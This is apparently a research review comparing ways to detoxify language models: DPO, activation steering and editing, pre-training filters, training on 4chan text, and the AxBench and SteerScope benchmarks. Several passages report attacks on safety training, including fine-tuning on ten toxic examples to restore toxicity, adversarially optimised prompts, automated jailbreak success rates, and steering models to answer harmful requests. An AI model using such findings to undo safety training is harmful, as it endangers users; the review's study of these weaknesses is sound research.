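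Lee and colleagues set the steering strength so that steering and DPO gave GPT-2 roughly the same perplexity. DPO still reduced toxicity more, with a Perspective score of 0.208 compared with 0.245 for steering.

These results apply to a fixed shift at a single layer. Neither study tested more selective methods, such as AURA or gated steering, so the results can't show that DPO is better than steering in general.

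### Editing activations to imitate DPO

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's pattern of small, widespread changes without a DPO-trained model. Their method, activation editing, uses only a toxicity direction and the original model's activation scores. It lowers the scores of neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raises those of neurons whose vectors point away from it, by a fixed percentage of each score's absolute value. With a 1% change, scores of 2 and −0.5 become 1.98 and −0.505 on neurons that point towards toxicity, and 2.02 and −0.495 on neurons that point away from it.

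In their recommended version, the researchers changed the scores of 55% of the neurons by 1%, choosing those most strongly aligned with or against the probe. F1 here measures how many words a model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real text, so a higher score is better.

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, editing | F1, untreated | F1, DPO | F1, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
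| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Editing reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models, without changing any weights. An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's toxicity after DPO as 0.221, but editing would still have reduced it more. Changing 80% of the neurons lowered toxicity much further, to 0.045 in Llama and 0.038 in Mistral, but also lowered F1 further.

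A second version doesn't use the probe. It takes the average of five swearwords' vectors in the model's vocabulary and subtracts the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 60% of the neurons changed, this version did better than DPO in Gemma and Mistral and somewhat worse in GPT-2 and Llama, even though it uses only ten words.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) describes another alternative, which removes a set of toxic directions from the model's weights. Unlike steering, this edit is permanent. It was almost always more effective than DPO and worked with as few as 50 examples.

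### Whether editing outperforms DPO

Yang and colleagues write that their method outperforms DPO at reducing toxicity while preserving perplexity. The figures support this for most settings, but editing lowered Llama's F1 by 13%, compared with only 2% for DPO. None of the edited versions matched DPO's F1 of 0.221. The closest reached 0.210, and its toxicity of 0.258 was also higher than DPO's.

DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity, from about 7 to 15, while editing left it at about 7. Editing therefore did less damage than DPO as measured by perplexity, but more as measured by F1, and the study has no human ratings to show which method harmed quality more. Perplexity also seems insensitive to whatever editing damages, because GPT-2's perplexity stayed the same in all six edited versions in the main comparison while F1 fell in every one. However, Llama's perplexity rose to more than 300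 when Yang and colleagues edited 80% of its neurons without the probe.

The choice of settings also favoured editing. The researchers tried several editing settings and highlighted those that competed best with DPO, apparently choosing and testing them on the same prompts. They tuned DPO's penalty to keep perplexity and F1 near their original values. With a weaker penalty, DPO might have reduced toxicity further at the cost of some F1, as editing did. A fairer test would compare the two at the same F1.

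The training data may also have hurt DPO's results. The pairs came from Wikipedia sentences, which are very different from the hostile web text in the test. If the larger models were trained on the continuations GPT-2 wrote for the earlier study, they learned to prefer the style of a much weaker model, which might partly explain Llama's higher perplexity.

Another problem is that the probe and Detoxify were both trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, so the probe's direction may reflect what Detoxify detects better than what people find offensive. DPO was exposed to the same bias because a probe guided the writing of the toxic examples, but editing acts directly on the probe's direction.

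Yang and colleagues also tested only 20 generated tokens per prompt, about one sentence, which is too short to show whether a model later becomes repetitive or abusive. They always took the most likely token, which hides less likely toxic continuations that would sometimes appear in ordinary use.

The results are still good evidence that editing activations can reproduce most of DPO's effect on toxicity in these four models. They don't establish that editing is better than DPO, and for Llama they suggest that DPO is better if F1 is the more reliable measure of quality.

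### One direction or many small changes

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that DPO amounts to adding a single steering vector. The researchers used DPO to train a Llama model with seven billion weights on general preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then measured how its final-layer activations had changed on new prompts. The change pointed in almost the same direction every time, with cosine similarities mostly in the high 0.9s. Adding the average change to the original model's activations made its answers less toxic and more like those of the DPO-trained model. Subtracting it from the DPO-trained model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour.

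This is compatible with what Yang and colleagues found, because many small changes to individual neurons can add up to nearly the same total shift for every prompt. It also fits the consistent shift that Lee and colleagues had already seen in GPT-2, and it suggests why simple steering did worse than DPO. The probe's direction is the one that best separates toxic comments from harmless ones, and DPO may move the activations in a different direction. But finding DPO's own direction this way requires running DPO first, so the vector doesn't save any training.

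Part of the argument is mathematical. If h is the model's final list of activations, and e⁺ and e⁻ are the vectors that the model stores for a preferred and a rejected next token, then

ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

Moving h in the direction e⁺ − e⁻ makes the preferred token more likely relative to the other. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, accept the equation but point out that the direction depends on the two tokens. One training pair might set "friend" against "idiot", and another "art" against "trash". For whole answers, the equation holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. A single direction for all prompts is therefore an approximation, and it can't represent behaviour that should depend on the context, such as allowing an insult in a quotation but not in a reply.

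Researchers also disagree about where in the network the change occurs. *Alignment may be localized*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the effect of general preference training was concentrated in a small group of activations in the middle layers. Copying those activations into the original model made it behave more as people preferred. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity mostly grew towards the last layers, but they had taken their probe from the final layer, which may have exaggerated the trend. The post also deals with preferences in general, and toxicity may work differently.

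### Removed or suppressed

Yang and colleagues' results indicate that DPO suppresses toxicity rather than removing it. The value vectors that promote abuse barely change, and the model becomes polite because many slight shifts outweigh their effect. The researchers infer that a small disruption almost anywhere in the network could make the model toxic again, but they didn't test this.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested how easily toxicity comes back after DPO. DPO had lowered GPT-2 Medium's Perspective score from 0.513 to 0.224. Brief fine-tuning on just ten toxic examples raised it to 0.357, undoing nearly half of the improvement. The same fine-tuning raised Gemma 2B's score from 0.244 to 0.304, undoing about a quarter. Prompts optimised to defeat the training raised GPT-2's score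 to 0.660, well above the untreated model's, but Gemma's only to 0.269, so the training's fragility evidently depends on the model.

Models also retain information about toxicity after DPO. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO to cut the share of toxic replies from a small Gemma model from 23% to 11%. New probes trained on the resulting model's activations could still partly distinguish toxic replies from non-toxic ones, with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Wehner and Fritz ran the experiment once and tested 100 prompts, so the figures are rough. A model needs such information to recognise and avoid abuse, or to help a moderator, so retaining it isn't necessarily a fault.

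Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues nevertheless tried to erase the ability to produce toxic text. They trained a small classifier to distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones by their activations, and trained the model to make the two indistinguishable while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original. This lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity to 0.206, and fine-tuning on the ten toxic examples raised it to 0.294. The model was harder to make toxic again than after DPO, but, as with DPO, some of the ability remained.

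## Training on 4chan text: whether toxic data should be filtered out

Preference training leaves much of a model's ability to produce abuse in place, so many developers filter toxic text out of their pre-training data. Filtering lowers toxicity, but it also removes harmless writing and makes models worse at recognising abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and obscenity, to the training text. The resulting models were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify.

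### The case for filtering

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, sum up the case for acting on the training data as "alignment is *not* unlearning".

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of filtering. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages that already excluded pages containing words on a list of obscenities. For the filtered versions, they kept only documents with Perspective toxicity scores below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The table shows toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, and perplexity on C4 text, which is converted from the published losses.

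| Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 44% | 10.7 |
| 85% | 63% | 28% | 11.2 |
| 57% | 56% | 20% | 11.9 |
| 22% | 41% | 17% | 14.3 |

Welbl and colleagues also filtered the model's output. They generated up to four continuations of each prompt, scored them with a separate classifier, and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the least toxic of the four if none scored that low. Combined with the strictest training filter, this lowered the probabilities to 8% for toxic prompts and 1% for non-toxic ones. The best earlier figures, which Gehman and colleagues had obtained with the steering method PPLM, were 49% and 17%, so toxicity fell 6-fold and 17-fold respectively. These factors are approximate because the PPLM figures come from ten continuations per prompt and possibly from an older version of Perspective.

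### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to judge 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. The raters' judgments confirmed that every method reduced toxicity, and put the methods in much the same order as Perspective's scores.

When a strongly detoxified model wrote a continuation that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters usually judged it harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. The models produced so little real abuse that most of what Perspective flagged was flagged by mistake. Lowering the scores further would mainly teach a model to avoid whatever Perspective misjudges.

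### The cost to minority speech

The strictest filter raised perplexity to roughly that of a model less than a third the size trained on unfiltered text. Much of this increase probably came from discarding so much text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents reach the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, so nearly everything the filter removed was non-toxic by that standard.

Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The model trained on unfiltered data predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but the increase was larger for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

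African American English makes up only about 0.07% of C4's documents, and the model trained on unfiltered data already predicted it poorly. Filtering widened the gap between how well the model predicted this dialect and how well it predicted the English more typical of white Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They tested four methods on the medium-sized GPT-2. None filtered the pre-training data, but one took a similar approach by training the model further on non-toxic comments only. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including pairs with the same content in African American and white-aligned English. Another of the methods, PPLM, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

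Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and white-aligned English. The unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. With GeDi, a method that uses a second, smaller model to adjust a model's predictions, it was about 400 times as high at the highest strength. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

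Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used by all four methods. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and words for minorities are over-represented in toxic comments, the same imbalance that caused errors in Perspective. A method that learns from these labels makes the model avoid the dialect and words for minorities as well as abuse. Speakers of the dialect may then have to change how they write for a product to work properly.

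The side effects of filtering depend on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that named real people. A popular list of forbidden words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. Perspective removed far fewer, at nearly equal rates (0.13% and 0.11%). Perspective's result is reassuring about gender, but the test didn't cover dialect.

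### The cost to recognising toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested whether filtering training data harms a model's ability to recognise abuse. They pre-trained models with 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered data, then fine-tuned each one on the same recognition tasks and on question answering. Their version of C4 still contained the pages with words from a list of obscenities. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of that data.

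| Documents removed | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Most toxic 5% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering out more toxic text made the model less likely to write abuse but worse at recognising it. The model that recognised abuse best was trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for moderation models.

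The researchers suggest that filtering may have worsened question answering simply because it left less data to train on. The inverse filter is some evidence against this, since removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved the answers. However, differences of a percent or two between single models could be chance.

The trade-off is also fairly mild. Removing the most toxic 14% of documents cut toxic generation by almost a quarter and lowered recognition of toxic text by 1.6%. Only the strictest filter reduced recognition substantially, mostly on a test of deliberately tricky hate speech, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Moderate filtering seems worthwhile for a model that people will use without further training.

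### Why more toxic text might help

Few people now use a base model directly, so Li and colleagues asked what happens after steering or fine-tuning. For steering, they used inference-time intervention, a method from earlier work led by Kenneth Li. They reasoned that if developers can't easily remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, making that knowledge clearer might make it easier to control.

Their argument rests on an idea called superposition. A model seems to represent more features, such as toxicity, anger or informality, than it has activations in a layer. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, and changing one feature also changes others. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

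entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction vector of length 1. Entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all others and 1 for a feature that lies along the same line as another.

If informality has the direction (0.8, 0.6), its overlap with the toxicity direction from the earlier examples, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Steering by subtracting twice the toxicity direction would then also move the text 1.92 towards formality, so a friendly message might become stiff. If informality had the direction (0.8, −0.6) instead, the overlap would be 0, and the same steering would not change the tone.

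To see how the amount of data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny models with only four activations per layer on artificial sequences from three sources. The sequences had twelve features in all. Even if twelve directions are spread as evenly as possible in four dimensions, the overlap can't fall below

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

In practice, features with plenty of data had an entanglement of about 0.8. When one source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more data from that source. A heavily filtered collection contains little toxic data, so the direction for toxicity may overlap with those of common, harmless features. Steering against toxicity would then damage ordinary text.

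### Training Olmo on 4chan

To test this in a language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, and added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%. They trained two models for each mixture. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a bad result could not come from having less of it. But the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall.

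The researchers then trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads in each model to tell toxic statements from harmless ones in ToxiGen. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters because inference-time intervention steers only the heads with the most accurate probes, 30 in this experiment.

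This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny models. In Olmo they measured how well a probe can detect toxicity, and a direction can be easy to detect while still overlapping with harmless features.

The 4chan text did not visibly harm the models' general knowledge. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, scores on the MMLU exam rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All these scores are close to what guessing would produce, so they are weak evidence about the text's effect.

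### The results

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from each of ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They highlighted the model trained with 10% 4chan text, which gave the best results with steering. The table below compares it with the clean model.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
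|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

They also measured the loss on ordinary web text. Converted to perplexity, the figures are:

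| Treatment | Clean | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Medium steering | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Strong steering | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Without treatment, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. But with any of the six treatments, the model trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Beyond 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective again, but the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

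### How strong the evidence is

Comparing models steered at the same strength gives the most impressive results but overstates the 4chan model's advantage. Strong steering cut its ToxiGen score to 2.6 but nearly doubled its perplexity, while the clean model's perplexity rose by only a third. The method scales each shift to the spread of an attention head's activations, so the same setting may alter the 4chan model more.

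It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since they do similar damage, with perplexities of 17.3 and 17.8. At these settings the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With milder steering, the 4chan model had an advantage on both tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, weak steering reduced its toxicity to about the level the clean model reached with medium steering, and its perplexity was lower. The benefit of training on 4chan text is therefore large for hateful statements about minorities and modest for ordinary web text.

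Li and colleagues write that weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than every baseline and had the lowest loss. But on RealToxicityPrompts, strong steering of the clean model gave a lower toxicity score (13.3 against 20.1), and several milder treatments had a slightly lower loss.

The experiment is also a poor comparison of steering and fine-tuning, because the steering used examples labelled for toxicity while the fine-tuning used general-purpose data. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used collections of instructions, including some on coding, and for DPO they used UltraFeedback, a collection of general preferences. As one would expect, training on this data hardly detoxified the clean model. Yang and colleagues trained with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations instead, and found that DPO reduced toxicity more than simple steering did.

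Even with general-purpose data, DPO lowered the 4chan model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0, with a perplexity of 15.3. Medium steering lowered it only to 14.3 and did more damage to the model, with a perplexity of 17.3. On ToxiGen, however, even weak steering was much more effective than DPO, so neither test alone is enough to judge which method is better.

It is unclear why training on general preferences helped the 4chan model so much more than the clean one. The reason may be that the 4chan model had a more distinct toxicity direction. Or training on helpful answers may have taught it to stop writing like a forum poster, a habit the clean model didn't have, and so removed much of the abuse it had picked up from 4chan.

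The team also tried an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced the success rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The 15-prompt difference between the two steered models could be chance, and a model with a perplexity of 25.3 may fail to comply partly because it writes badly.

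All these models are small, with about a billion weights, and were trained on some 20 to 26 billion tokens of text. Commercial models are trained on hundreds of times as much, so even a well-filtered collection may contain enough abuse for the model to learn a clear direction for it. If so, adding more would help little. The toxicity scores also come only from Perspective, which has known biases, and no human raters checked them.

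### What 4chan text contains

Many 4chan posts are evidently ordinary chat, although Li and colleagues describe the forum as almost completely toxic. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) scored messages from 100,000 discussions in a collection of 4chan posts, and the mean Perspective score was only 0.19. Conversations they had Google's Gemini write from scratch averaged 0.14. Perspective misses some hatred, but the scores are low enough that "10% toxic data" should be read as 10% 4chan text.

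Besides being more abusive than C4, 4chan text is informal, argumentative and full of slang. The benefit of training on it might come from any of these features, and Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on civil forum posts.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) did include such a comparison. The team took a nearly finished Olmo model with a billion weights and replaced about 5% of its last four billion training tokens with text from toxic Reddit documents. The model became better at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. When they added only the non-toxic sentences, recognition didn't improve. Models therefore seem to learn recognition from the abuse itself, which supports part of Li and colleagues' account. But Wang and colleagues didn't steer their models, and nobody seems to have independently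 replicated the steering and DPO results.

### Alternatives to deleting toxic text

Wang and colleagues also found a way to get the better recognition without the extra toxicity. During training, the model reads every token but isn't trained to predict those that a classifier marks as toxic or possibly toxic. In "You pathetic liar, you owe her an apology", the model wouldn't be trained to predict "pathetic liar", but it would still learn to predict "apology" from a context that includes the insult. Models trained this way recognised toxicity better than the one trained normally on the same Reddit text, and produced less of it. Both advantages remained after instruction training.

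*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a related method that estimates how much individual training tokens contribute to a model's toxicity and suppresses their effect during training. Models trained this way were up to ten times less toxic than untreated models and up to three times less toxic than models treated with DPO.

Developers can also rewrite toxic text. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini remove the abuse from the 4chan messages while keeping any facts, which lowered the mean score from 0.19 to 0.13. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages answered 92% of questions about those facts correctly. Rewriting takes a lot of computing, up to about a third as much as training a model on the same data, but a developer can reuse the result.

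Maini and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They filtered the data, rewrote harmful pages with explanations, added examples of refusals and marked the remaining unsafe passages with a tag the model could later avoid. One rewrite turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused acceptable requests somewhat more often.

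Filtering on its own was less reliable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtered models from that project, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning meant to restore harmful behaviour. But when the same team filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for their own models, which had 6.9 billion weights, the models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text.

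O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise knowledge but not general tendencies. A model can't work out a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it can be rude using words and attitudes found in almost any novel. This hypothesis fits the evidence well and explains why a developer might reasonably filter out weapons research strictly and insults only lightly.

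### What developers say they filter

Companies disclose little about what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and found that recent ones described filtering only in general terms. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on Claude and Grok-2. Researchers also disagree about whether Meta filtered the data for Llama 3. Stranisci and Hardmeier say Meta detected toxic text without removing it, while Wang and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models with filtered data.

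By August 2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filter pre-training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent example. Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and they plan to add filters for individual harms. They also trained a separate model for safety and merged what it had learned into the final one. They don't say how strict the filters were or how much each step contributed.

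No developer is known to have added 4chan text to make a product safer, and the evidence so far wouldn't justify it. Li and colleagues call their finding a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong for one experiment on small models. The approach is also risky for models that anyone can download, because a user who leaves out the steering gets the untreated model, which scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the clean model. The studies support moderate filters, and checking what they remove, more than either extreme.

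## AxBench and later comparisons of steering, fine-tuning and prompting

The 4chan experiment couldn't show whether steering or fine-tuning works better, because only the steering used examples labelled for toxicity. A fairer comparison gives every method the same task and includes the simplest alternative, a well-written prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on the chat versions of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, both well ahead of most kinds of steering. Some newer steering methods outscore prompting on the same measure, but have more side effects.

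### How AxBench works

The task in AxBench is to make a model include a given concept in its answers. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and a user asks how to cook rice, the model should answer the question and mention the bridge. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a public list of descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They tested two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer, and prepared 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained it.

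For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. For fine-tuning, they trained models on the examples that contained the concept. Most of the steering methods used the examples to find a direction in the model's activations.

Each method then answered ten everyday requests per concept, in at most 128 tokens. If a method had an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best setting on five requests and scored it on the other five. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the request (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

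score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the rice gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

### What AxBench found

The table gives scores out of 2, averaged over the two layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn a change to the activations.

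| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |

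Prompting's lead comes entirely from its results on the larger model, which presumably follows instructions better. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on that model and got almost the same score, 1.079. The result for full fine-tuning is less certain than the others, because Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts.

The ranking of fine-tuning above steering depends partly on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because it requires training, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it is steering in the sense used above. Without LoReFT, fine-tuning still scores higher than the remaining steering methods, though only slightly higher than ReFT-r1. Training alone doesn't explain why LoReFT and ReFT-r1 did well, since another trained steering vector scored only 0.03.

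AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference of averages, with an AUROC of 0.94, and a linear probe were among the best detectors, but steering with the probe's direction scored only 0.10. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor for controlling it, which may partly explain why steering with a probe's direction did worse than DPO on four models.

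### Adding a concept is not the same as removing toxicity

AxBench gives a model a higher score for saying something it would not normally say. Detoxification has the opposite aim, and a chat model's responses to everyday requests contain almost no toxicity to remove. A method could therefore be excellent at adding mentions of bridges to recipes and still fail to prevent an insult in a heated argument.

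The AxBench concepts also differ from toxicity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours concepts tied to particular words over more abstract ones, whereas toxicity also depends on tone and context. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) found 24 papers that compared prompting with methods that change a model's internal representations. The internal methods controlled the intended behaviour better in 75% of cases, and often did less harm to general abilities. Many of those papers probably introduced the winning method, which would bias the comparison in its favour. Still, the survey suggests that prompting's advantage in AxBench may not extend far beyond concrete subject matter.

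Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that prompting a chat model can seem an unfair baseline, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. That training is a good reason to choose prompting for a chatbot. AxBench provides little evidence of how well prompting would work on a base model, which has had no such training.

### Methods that narrowed the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features by checking which ones responded to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with particular tags, such as "baseball". They also kept only features that seemed able to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score but still scored below prompting.

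*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a different way to train the steering. Like DPO, RePS learns from pairs of answers. Training makes the answer containing the concept more likely than the ordinary one when the steering is on, and less likely when it is reversed. Unlike DPO, RePS has no penalty for moving away from the original model, because the original model would be very unlikely to give an answer about rice and bridges.

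RePS is more relevant to toxicity than the original AxBench because it can also suppress a concept. If w is the learned direction, with length 1, the method replaces the activations h with

h − max(0, h · w) × w

This removes any positive projection along w. Text with a projection of zero or less doesn't change, so the method avoids the damage that a fixed shift does to harmless recipes. Across Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, RePS narrowed the gap with prompting when it was used to add concepts. When it was used to suppress them, it also kept working under adversarial prompts that made the model ignore an instruction to avoid the concept.

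### The side effects of a higher score

AxBench's three ratings don't measure whether a steered model has become worse at arithmetic or more likely to help a criminal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues published SteerScope, a broader set of tests, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models using 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

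The table shows part of their results for Gemma 2 2B on English requests. All three columns give changes from the untreated model on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR, a recent steering method, learns a direction and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
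| Standard prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly and also beat prompting on the overall score from AxBench, but its answers strayed further from the request. On the 9B model, its side effects averaged 0.12 across eleven measures, each rescaled to a common range. Yang and colleagues found that, on both models, every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than a tailored prompt also had greater side effects. The fine-tuned models in the table likewise expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt but had greater side effects.

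A-PSR is the better choice if a developer must have the strongest possible effect, and prompting is better if the rest of the answer matters more. For a public chatbot, the rest of the answer should usually matter more, because most conversations involve no abuse.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. The standard prompt did worse than the tailored one in all three columns, so steering can look better when a study compares it with a carelessly written prompt.

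Yang and colleagues also gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, LoRA and A-PSR each kept 92%, and difference of averages kept 46%. Most methods still inserted the concept about as well as in English, but the models' answers became less relevant and less fluent. If the same is true of toxicity, a direction taken from English insults might still reduce abuse in Korean but do more harm to ordinary Korean text.

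### Changes nobody intended

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how steering affects behaviour it is not meant to alter. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In separate experiments, they made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, less likely to invent facts, or less biased. They measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven areas.

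They summarise the unintended changes in a figure called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

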